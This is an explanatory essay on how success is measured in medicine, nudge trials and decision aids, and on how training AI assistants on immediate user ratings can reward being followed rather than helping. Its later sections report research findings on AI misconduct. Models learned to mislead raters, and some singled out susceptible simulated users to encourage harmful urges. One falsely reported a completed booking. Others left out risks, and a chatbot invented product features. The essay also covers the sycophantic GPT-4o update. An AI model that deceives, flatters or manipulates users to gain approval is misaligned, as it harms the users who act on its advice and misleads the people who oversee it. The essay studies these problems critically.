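The biggest difference between a prescription and a chatbot's suggestion is how much people already know about whether it works. By the time a doctor prescribes a statin, large trials have usually compared the drug with a placebo. So when the MI FREEE trial failed to show a clear benefit, it was reasonable to blame the small rise in adherence and keep believing that the drugs work. Where the evidence for a treatment is very strong, adherence can even be a decent measure of success. Scialli and colleagues give the example of the contraceptive pill. About 0.3% of women who take it perfectly become pregnant in the first year, compared with 9% of those who take it inconsistently. Medical guidelines reflect differences in the strength of evidence by making some recommendations strong and others weak.

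Most advice from AI assistants has no such evidence behind it. Nobody has run a trial of sending a particular apology to a particular friend, or of asking a manager for a promotion this month instead of next. When people in a trial act on an assistant's advice more but are no better off, as in the UK trial, bad advice is harder to dismiss as the reason because no earlier trials have shown that the advice works.

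Some suggestions, such as more exercise or exercises from CBT, are exceptions because a good deal of research supports them. But that research applies to people like those who took part in it, and the assistant still has to work out whether the user is one of them. CAST is a warning against using evidence too loosely, because it is easy to mistake "this is linked to better health" for "doing this will make you healthier".

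A pill is also the same for everyone who takes it, while an assistant writes new advice for each person. Researchers can't test every piece of advice separately, but they can test a way of advising by randomly assigning users to different versions of an assistant and checking later how they are doing. Developers can run large trials more easily than cardiologists can. A trial 70 times the size of MI FREEE would need about 400,000 patients, far too many for a hospital study. The most popular assistants have many times that number of users, and some would presumably agree to answer a few questions a month later.

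Medicine's experience with people who don't follow advice applies more directly to AI assistants. Patients often stop taking a drug because of its cost or side effects, or because they see no benefit. In one Swedish study that Scialli and colleagues cite, patients deliberately skipped blood-pressure drugs, mainly to limit side effects. Scialli and colleagues recommend that when this happens, doctors find out what the patient thinks is wrong with the treatment. An assistant could do the same. If a user comes back without having sent the message to her friend, her reasons may be the best information the assistant will get about whether she should send it.

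## What nudge and decision-aid trials count as success

An assistant can ask a user why she hasn't sent a message, which leaves the decision with her, or it can draft the message and put a "send" button underneath, which would probably get more messages sent. Researchers have tested both approaches for decades, mostly without AI. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing prices much. A decision aid is a tool, such as a booklet or video, that explains the options, their likely results and the trade-offs so that people can choose by their own values.

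Nudge trials usually count how many more people do something the designers think is good for them, such as saving for retirement. Decision-aid trials count how many people understand their options and choose what fits their values, so an aid can succeed even if fewer people accept the treatment. Neither count directly measures whether people end up better off.

### A better repayment setting and the same debt

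*The semblance of success in nudging consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a nudge on 40,708 new UK credit cards. The nudge stopped many people from paying only the minimum each month but did not significantly reduce their debt. Customers who set up automatic payments normally see options to pay the full balance, a fixed amount or the minimum. For about half of the customers, chosen at random, the lender removed the minimum from the screen, though they could still get it by phoning.

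Someone who pays only the minimum on a £1,000 debt at 18.9% interest, with no new spending, needs eighteen and a half years to clear it, because the minimum payment shrinks along with the debt. Paying a fixed £25 a month clears it in about five years and saves more than £750 in interest.

The nudge cut the share of customers who set up minimum payments from 36.9% to 9.6%. About six months later, 23% of the nudged group paid exactly the minimum, compared with 30% of the others. But the nudged group's average debt was £4 higher (interval £30 lower to £38 higher). Guttman-Kenney and colleagues calculate that the change in payment settings should have cut debt by about 4.5% if people had changed nothing else. That is nearly £90 per card, far more than the largest reduction in the interval.

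Many customers chose a fixed payment only slightly above the minimum, and as their balances grew, the minimum caught up with it. The nudge led about 4% of customers to set up no automatic payment at all, and missed payments became slightly more common. Over seven statements, customers who did pay automatically paid £62 more that way than similar customers in the comparison group, but £57 less by hand. This last comparison is less reliable than the others because the nudge affected who had automatic payments.

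The researchers think most people had no spare cash. They had bank records for 3,753 of the customers, half of whom had seen their balance fall to £5 or less at some point in the three months before they opened the card. The nudge did not clearly reduce debt among customers with more cash either, but many of them already paid in full.

A second lender joined the trial but withdrew after a week, worried by how strongly the nudge was affecting payment settings. It had seen only the change in behaviour, which gave good reason to expect debt to fall.

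### Retirement saving and payment reminders

Automatic enrolment, perhaps the most famous nudge, signs employees up to a workplace pension unless they opt out. Many employers add automatic escalation, which raises employees' contributions each year unless they object. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that introduced one or both policies for new staff. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

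Earlier researchers mostly studied people who stayed in their jobs, often over short periods. When Choi and colleagues similarly project forward from the first year, they estimate that saving rises by an average of 2.6% of income. When they account for what happened later, the estimate falls to 0.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Part of the difference comes from the people who were not nudged. They started saving later but raised their contributions faster, which erased much of the nudged employees' early lead. The nudged employees also undid some of the effect. Only 43% accepted the first automatic increase and 29% the third, whereas an earlier study found acceptance of about 85%. When people changed jobs, they took 42% of the money out as cash, and many lost employer contributions because they had not stayed long enough to keep them.

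There were only nine firms, and they did not introduce the policies at random. The estimate also assumes that people who leave join a similar employer and behave the same way there. Withdrawing savings isn't always a mistake, since someone who has just lost their job may need the money more now than at 70.

Payment reminders can reduce one kind of fee while raising another. In *Side Effects of Nudging*, Medina (2021) tested reminders on about 26,000 users of a Brazilian money-management app, all of whom had recently paid a late fee on a credit card. The reminders cut late fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees by 9%, because some people paid the card bill from a bank account that could not cover it. The sample was large enough to compare users with and without a history of overdrafts. Those with a history of overdrafts paid 5% more in total fees, while everyone else saved 15%.

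| Nudge | Change in behaviour | What absorbed the gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the minimum payment | Fewer people paid only the minimum | Low fixed amounts, missed payments, smaller manual payments | Debt unchanged |
| Automatic pension saving | More people saved early on | Others caught up; people opted out or withdrew savings | Saving up by 0.6% of income, not 2.6% |
| Card payment reminders | Fewer late payments | Overdrafts | Some users paid less in fees, others more |

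The app could have avoided much of the harm by checking, before it sent the reminder, whether the user tended to go overdrawn. An AI assistant often knows less about the user than the app does. Someone who asks how to stop paying late fees may not mention their overdraft, and without seeing the bank account, an assistant could reasonably think that setting up an automatic payment is good advice.

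People don't always offset a nudge's effect elsewhere, and when they do, they can still end up better off. *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (Medina and Pagel, 2023) analysed text messages that encouraged 3.1 million bank customers to save. The most responsive customers saved 5.1% more by spending less, and their card debt did not rise. *When Nudges Spill Over* (Brown, Grodzicki and Medina, 2023) found that a US law limiting the marketing of credit cards to students raised student loan balances by 8.4%. The switch probably helped students, because credit cards charge high interest and many students managed card debt badly. The paper's model implies that the law left them better off, though it might have looked like a failure in a trial that measured only total borrowing.

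Most nudge researchers would have missed these effects. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Beshears and Kosowsky of 174 nudge papers. Only 17 of those papers looked at long-term effects, and only 12 looked at behaviour that might offset the nudge.

### Why the measured effects of nudges shrank

Even the effects on behaviour turned out smaller than the published research suggested. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is substantial for a cheap intervention. It also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successful trials more readily than unsuccessful ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found an adjusted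 average of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

Publication bias is worst when trials are small. Suppose a nudge raises the share of people who act by 1.4 percentage points, and researchers test it in many small trials, each with a standard error of 3 points. A result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 5.9 points. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be at least four times the true effect, even if every team reports its data honestly.

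DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem by obtaining every trial that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. These trials raised the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

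The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates the evidence. An average near zero can include some nudges that work well and many that do nothing, and they found that effects varied a lot. The nudge units' complete records show a small average effect that is clearly above zero. Hiding the minimum payment undoubtedly changed which settings people chose.

AI advice is a strong influence by these standards. The 16-point difference in following advice in the UK trial is more than ten times the nudge units' average, but the trial relied on self-reports, while the nudge units mostly used administrative records.

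### How economists test whether a nudge leaves people better off

Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, said that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. One way to test this is to let people experience a nudge and then ask what they would pay to keep it. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) did this with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save.

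About 10,000 households in New York state received the reports for a winter. They then chose between, for example, four more reports plus a $9 cheque and a $10 cheque without reports. Anyone who picked the first valued the reports at $1 or more. The choices were real, and some of them let people give up money to avoid the reports. From the answers, Allcott and Kessler could work out the gain to society:

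**gain per household = what the household would pay for the reports − cost of sending them + pollution avoided − profit lost by the energy company**

*The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the policy-trial research centre J-PAL, shows that the average household would pay $2.80 for another winter of energy reports, but 34% preferred not to get them even for free. Saving energy had cost households about $2.10 each in money, time, discomfort and guilt. The overall gain was $0.77 per household, and an evaluation that ignored those costs would have overstated it almost fourfold.

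Asking people what they would pay for a nudge works only if they can judge what it has done for them. It is reasonable to assume they can judge letters about heating after a winter of reading them and paying the bills, but less reasonable to assume they can judge advice from an AI. Sabour and colleagues found that people rated a manipulative assistant as helpful about as often as one meant to help them, so they might well have paid to keep the manipulative one.

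The other approach is to find out whose behaviour the nudge changes. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, argue that the average effect can mislead because a nudge may change the wrong people's behaviour. Their example is a health warning on sugary drinks. People who pay no attention to their health drink too much and ignore the warning. Health-conscious people, who were already drinking the right amount for them, heed it and give up something they enjoyed.

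The mathematics is fairly simple. Call the amount by which someone overvalues a drink their distortion, so that it is negative if they undervalue it. Economists often approximate the harm from such a mistake as proportional to its square, since small misjudgements rarely change what anyone buys and matter little when they do. The average harm then depends on

**average squared distortion = (average distortion)² + variance of distortions**

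Suppose half of consumers overvalue a drink by 4 units and the other half value it correctly. A warning has no effect on the first half and lowers the second half's valuation by 3 units.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive half | 4 | 4 |
| Health-conscious half | 0 | −3 |
| Average distortion | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 4 | 12.25 |
| Average squared distortion | 8 | 12.5 |

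Sales fall and the average mistake shrinks by three-quarters, but the harm grows by more than half. This is related to the surrogate paradox. If the government already taxes the drink at the best rate, the tax corrects the average mistake and only the variance of the mistakes matters.

In experiments with real labels, Allcott and colleagues found that warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks, but more among people who were less biased towards the drinks. A graphic warning reduced demand more than an enlarged nutrition label did, but they estimated that it was the worse of the two. The effects of fuel-economy labels on cars also varied widely and were not clearly related to how mistaken buyers were. They estimated that, without any tax, the drink labels were slightly beneficial overall and the car labels slightly harmful.

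These estimates depend on knowing how biased each person is. For cars, the researchers could use how far someone drove to calculate what a more efficient model would save them, but the leases were hypothetical. For drinks, people could receive what they chose, but the researchers had to infer bias from questions about nutrition and self-control, which requires strong assumptions. Measuring how much someone overvalues an apology to a friend would be even harder. A developer could at least check whether an assistant's advice mostly changes the choices of people who seem to need it.

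### What decision aids improve

Decision aids leave each person to judge what is best for them, so no one else needs to know it. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) covered 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The decisions included whether to have a joint replaced, how to treat breast cancer and whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Most of the trials compared an aid with usual care.

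| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) |
| People with an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many (1.61 to 2.34) |
| People making an informed choice that matched their values | 1.75 times as many (1.44 to 2.13) |
| Regret about the decision, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) |

The first three results are impressive for nudge research, and they come from dozens of trials. People predictably know more about a treatment just after reading about it, but without that reading, many would have gone into surgery with a badly mistaken idea of the odds.

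Regret barely changed. So decision aids have their own gap, where people choose better by the researchers' standards but don't detectably feel better about the choice later. Regret may be a poor test, though, because a patient can regret a sensible operation that went wrong, or be content with an unnecessary one without ever learning that it was unnecessary. The interval rules out more than a small average improvement in regret, whereas knowledge clearly rose, so knowing more about a decision is at best loosely connected to being happy with it.

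### More informed choices and fewer people screened

The two traditions would sometimes disagree about whether the same trial succeeded. In *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening among adults with low education*, Smith, Trevena and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 572 Australians aged 55 to 64 to receive either a booklet and DVD or the national screening programme's standard leaflet. The booklet and DVD used plain language and pictures to explain how likely screening was to help and what could go wrong. Everyone was offered a home test kit.

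| | Standard leaflet | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 12 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Favourable attitude to screening | 65% | 51% |
| Completed the test | 75% | 59% |
| Made an informed choice | 12% | 34% |

Informed choice nearly tripled and screening fell by 16 points. A screening programme that measured success by uptake would have withdrawn the aid.

The harm from the fall in uptake depends on how much the test helps. If, for illustration, regular screening prevented two bowel cancer deaths per 1,000 people over a decade and the 16-point fall lasted, there would be about 0.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people invited. Some people would accept that risk to avoid the tests, false alarms and follow-up procedures, and others would not. Someone who values informed choice can object that the standard leaflet got its higher uptake from people who did not know what they were agreeing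 to, but someone who cares most about deaths can reply that the extra deaths matter just as much when everyone has read the booklet.

This means that it can be a good result when users follow an AI assistant's advice less often. If an assistant explains the drawbacks of its own suggestion and fewer users take it, the explanation may have put off people the suggestion did not suit, but it may also have put off some who would have benefited. Smith and colleagues' data cannot show which happened in their study, because the researchers did not track people for long enough to see who became ill.

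### How researchers score an informed choice

The usual method for measuring informed choice comes from *A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001). Researchers test what people know, ask how they feel about the option and record what they do. A choice counts as informed only if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their attitude, going ahead if it is positive and declining if it is negative.

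The score depends heavily on where researchers set the pass mark for knowledge. In Smith and colleagues' trial, 65% of the people with the standard leaflet favoured screening and 75% completed the test, so at least 40% must have done both, assuming the two figures cover the same people. Only 12% made an informed choice, so at least 28% did what they wanted and failed only on knowledge. An easier quiz would have raised the score without changing anyone's decision. Researchers also have to decide which facts matter, and a person may reasonably care about one that isn't on the quiz.

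Attitudes are a different problem because people tend to adjust them to fit what they have already done. If researchers ask afterwards, attitudes may match actions more closely than they did at the time of the choice. If they ask beforehand, they may count someone who wanted the test but lost the kit as having made a bad choice. The measure also doesn't account for people who would rather leave the decision to a doctor they trust. That can be sensible, and many people treat an AI assistant in much the same way, though with less reason to trust it.

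The measure is still useful because it takes account of what people know, which uptake does not. Both groups in a trial take the same quiz, so an arbitrary pass mark affects them both. But a high score does not show that a person's choice left them better off.

### An assistant that asked questions instead of giving answers

A conversational assistant could work as a decision aid by helping people think a choice through. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit, tested a version of this idea in August 2025. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and US, who answered questions designed to bring out four common errors of judgement. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, an assistant they could consult, an assistant they had to consult, or a reflective assistant they had to consult. All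 the assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers instructed the reflective one to ask open questions and not to give solutions.

In one question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. Half had paid a nonrefundable $300 for the hotel room, and the other half only $30. The money was gone either way, so the amount should not have affected the choice. But without AI, the larger payment made people 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel. The table shows how far each irrelevant detail swayed people, so smaller numbers are better.

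| Irrelevant detail | No AI | Assistant that gave answers | Reflective assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent on the hotel | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Bad luck on a route that is usually faster | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| A random number shown before an estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| An extra magazine offer that nobody should want | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

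The reflective assistant did not significantly reduce any of the four errors. The assistant that gave answers reduced three and made the fourth worse. It correctly told people that the unattractive magazine offer was there to push them towards the expensive subscription, but then recommended that subscription. The estimate of births is a weak test of judgement because the assistant could supply the figure.

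The reflective assistant did make people more consistent about a moral dilemma. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to stop it. With the reflective assistant, the gap between the two answers was about 14 points smaller than without AI. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one thinks the two cases are morally different, as many philosophers do.

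BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone two new questions, about gym memberships and a cinema ticket, that invited two of the same errors. The groups did equally well. The assistant that gave answers had helped people ignore money already spent, but they did not carry that lesson over to the cinema ticket. The reflective assistant had not clearly reduced either error even while people were using it.

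Of the people without AI, 94% finished the study, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary assistant and 65% of those who had to consult the reflective one. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculated that in the worst case this could reverse some of the results. The choices, such as picking a magazine subscription, were also hypothetical, so few people would have reflected deeply on them.

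The result is weak evidence against decision aids, because the reflective assistant left out the information that makes them work. The aids in the Cochrane review describe the options and how likely each outcome is, then prompt people to consider what matters to them. An assistant that only asks questions relies on what users already know, and users in the bowel screening trial knew little. A fairer test would give people the facts and the odds before asking what they want, and would need to run for longer than ten minutes. BIT's companion report, *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), urges developers to track how an assistant affects users' confidence and decisions over time, as well as whether it completes the task.

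## How training can reward being followed instead of helping

Developers who want to track how users fare over time have to work against the way they train assistants. Much of that training relies on what people think of a reply just after reading it, before anyone knows how the advice will turn out.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps in training an assistant. Developers start with a model that can already continue a piece of text, and train it to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to many prompts. Software scores each reply, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

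The scores can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, among other things. To score how much people like replies, developers collect ratings for a sample and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model can then score millions of replies that no one has read. Developers now also train models on written principles and AI-generated examples, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central part.

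### Ratings that arrive before the consequences

The woman with the strained friendship could rate the assistant's suggestion as soon as she read it, but she would not know for days how her friend would respond. Her rating is partly a forecast, and the assistant has just influenced that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set this out formally. In simplified form:

**rating = benefit the user can really expect + the user's excess optimism**

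Adding 0.1 to either term raises the reward by the same amount. Excess optimism is often easier to produce, since a reply only has to sound encouraging and leave out the drawbacks.

Suppose an assistant can either reassure users that their plan sounds right or question them about what might go wrong, sometimes suggesting a different plan. Each style's rating is the share of users who give it a thumbs-up. Its gain is the improvement in users' wellbeing compared with getting no advice, measured in points on a ten-point scale.

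| | Reassuring style | Questioning style |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Users who follow the advice | 78% | 60% |
| Later gain per follower | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average gain per user | 0 | 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

If the model uses the reassuring style in a share *p* of its conversations, its average rating is 0.72 + 0.08*p*. The rating is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes the model towards reassuring everyone. As the model moves from an even mix of the two styles to only reassuring, the average rating rises from 0.76 to 0.80 and the share of users who follow the advice rises from 69% to 78%, but the average gain falls from 0.15 points to zero. Developers usually also penalise a model for straying too far from its starting behaviour. This could preserve some of the questioning style, but training would still push the model towards reassurance.

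In this example, following rose because people were more likely to act on the style they liked, although training never rewarded following directly. If a developer added following to the score, the reassuring style would win by more. But if users had preferred the questioning style, the same training would have made them better off, even though fewer would have followed the advice. So the harm depends on how often the replies people like differ from the replies that help them.

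### Approval without accuracy

In an early experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They used questions with known answers so that they could measure approval and accuracy separately. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story or ten minutes to judge each program.

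After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of their story answers, depending on the reward model, and 14 points more of their programs. The models were hardly more accurate. People also got worse at catching mistakes, accepting 65% of wrong answers in one version of the story task, up from 41%, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%.

Later work casts doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Training could therefore make the answers sound better but could hardly make them more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised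 accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, but the original figures probably overstate the effect of normal training.

An assistant that gives personal advice has a similar limitation, because it gets only one side of a quarrel and the person rating its reply often has no more information. But missing information doesn't necessarily make a model worse. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling.

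### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the timing problem with a chatbot that helped customers choose products such as televisions. The chatbot could see each product's features, but customers had to ask it about them. After a purchase, the researchers could check whether the product did what the customer needed.

Researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulation of what happened next, such as a customer discovering that the new television lacked 8K resolution. Language models played both the customers and the raters during training. The researchers then tested the two versions with 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

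| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two versions almost equally, although the one trained on immediate ratings was much more likely to have misled them. In an example from the paper, that version falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

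The people in this test made pretend purchases in ten scenarios, and they did not try a chatbot without either kind of training. In the simulations, though, the researchers tracked a model as it was trained on immediate ratings, and the value of its advice fell steadily as its ratings rose. The models were small and are now old, but the same incentive applies to models of any size. A larger model might know more about televisions, but it would still earn a higher immediate rating by exaggerating.

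### Finding the users who can be influenced

A model may also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but 2% gave them for encouragement to act on the urge. The model learned to recognise that 2% from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

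This would be hard to detect from averages. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one where the assistant kept hitting an error when it tried to book a trip. The assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying that the booking had gone through, as it had learned to do without the filter.

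Another setting nearly rewarded the assistant for being followed. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. They argue that an assistant trained in a similar way could still learn to pick out the few real people who respond like this.

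A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. The raters also never act on the advice, so they know even less than the user about how it turned out.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week.

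The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably added to the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

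OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training. In a small user trial, ratings, preferences between replies and usage all looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. Usage is no better a guide than ratings, since Kirk and colleagues found that people can grow more attached to an AI while enjoying it less.

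OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks any training on thumbs-up data is risky. But OpenAI says the data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could use the ratings to find such failures without training on them.

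### Preferring advice that makes conflicts worse

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case, but ordinary assistants are sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

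The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer using any of those three measures to choose between the two would have picked the sycophantic AI.

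People may not notice sycophancy because it rarely sounds like flattery. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In an exploratory analysis for the paper's 2025 preprint, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

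The experiment measured what people intended to do, so it can't show whether anyone's friendship suffered. It also had no group without an AI, so some of the difference may have come from the other AI making people more willing to apologise. The right amount of agreement is also debatable. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, the researchers accept that no single human standard is ideal, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

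Sycophancy can also make an assistant look influential when it isn't, because users whose existing plans it approves will mostly go ahead with them.

### Messages that people regretted sending

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. They used a language model to find conversations in which a user might form false beliefs, defer to Claude on moral judgments, or let it make important personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential because such conversations could lead people away from their own values, but may not. Severe potential of each type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

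In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that the AI had written or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives. They had followed the advice exactly, but many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". Some of the messages led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the user. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, but the true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the assistant.

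The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. When there were signs that the user had already acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Both results are what we would expect from the timing problem, but the second is partly due to the method, because the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's expressions of regret.

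Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it. Most of these users showed no regret, even though some had lost money or ended relationships. Asking them again a month later might not have changed their ratings.

Training does not necessarily reward the replies that users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest did not substantially raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgment, so at least on these prompts, the training signal neither encouraged nor corrected the problem.

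### Why expert raters may not solve the problem

If users are poor judges of advice about their own lives, developers could ask people with more experience. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. The raters compared four replies to each of 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline: two popular Reddit comments, one reply from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. They did not know the source of each reply.

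The raters ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comment. The models' lead grew when the raters considered which advice would do the most good in the long run. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

But nobody found out whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined. The raters predicted long-term benefit from the text alone. Expert ratings like these may catch dangerous or foolish advice, but clear, warm, well-organised text makes a good impression whether or not the advice works. GPT-4o, the raters' favourite, was also the model in the 2025 version of the UK trial, where discussing a problem with it brought no lasting advantage over discussing a hobby. Both findings can be true, because advice can be better than a Reddit comment without improving anyone's life.

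### What is known about the UK trial

No study has traced the UK trial's result to a training signal. Luettgau and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare versions trained in different ways. They also detected no relationship between a chatbot's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. Perhaps a single conversation about a personal problem rarely does lasting good, however the assistant is trained. The experiments on training make it plausible that ratings contribute to the gap, but most used simulated users, and none followed real users for weeks.

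### Rewarding what happens later

Developers could ask users for a rating a week or a month after the conversation. The woman would then know whether her friend had replied. But many users would not answer, and those who did might differ from the rest. They would also have to guess how things would have gone without the advice, and they might blame the assistant for bad luck. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that people who still believed something false might keep giving high ratings. Rewarding later satisfaction could even make a model more likely to manage users' impressions over many conversations. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve, though their own attempts at such training were too unstable to test this.

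Simulating outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did in their experiment, removes the need to wait for real ones. The simulated outcome also need not depend on what the assistant told the user. Exaggerating a television's features can't make the simulated television any better, so it no longer raises the assistant's reward. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, but inaccuracy can still distort the advice. If the simulated friends forgive more readily than real ones do, training will produce an assistant that recommends too many apologies. Checking whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than predicting how a friend will take a message, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over a long time.

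The most direct remedy is to randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and measure how they are doing some weeks later. In the example with two styles, if wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer would need about 700 people per style for an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.30 points. Detecting the difference in thumbs-up ratings would take about 440 per style, so the outcome data is noisier but still usable. If only a fifth of users answered the follow-up, the developer would need to start with about 3,500 per style. Real differences are probably smaller, though, and could take thousands of answers per style to detect.

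Following up on outcomes also takes weeks and requires people to share information about their health or relationships. Individual replies are hard to score this way, because someone who has had 40 conversations in a month can't say which ones helped. The method therefore works better for choosing between finished versions of an assistant than for training one, which requires scores for huge numbers of replies.

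A developer who included outcomes in the score would have to decide how much weight to give them. In the example, the questioning style scores higher if one point of average wellbeing gain counts for more than 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.27 points on the rating scale. With a lower weight, the developer would still be training the assistant to reassure people, even though the score includes wellbeing.

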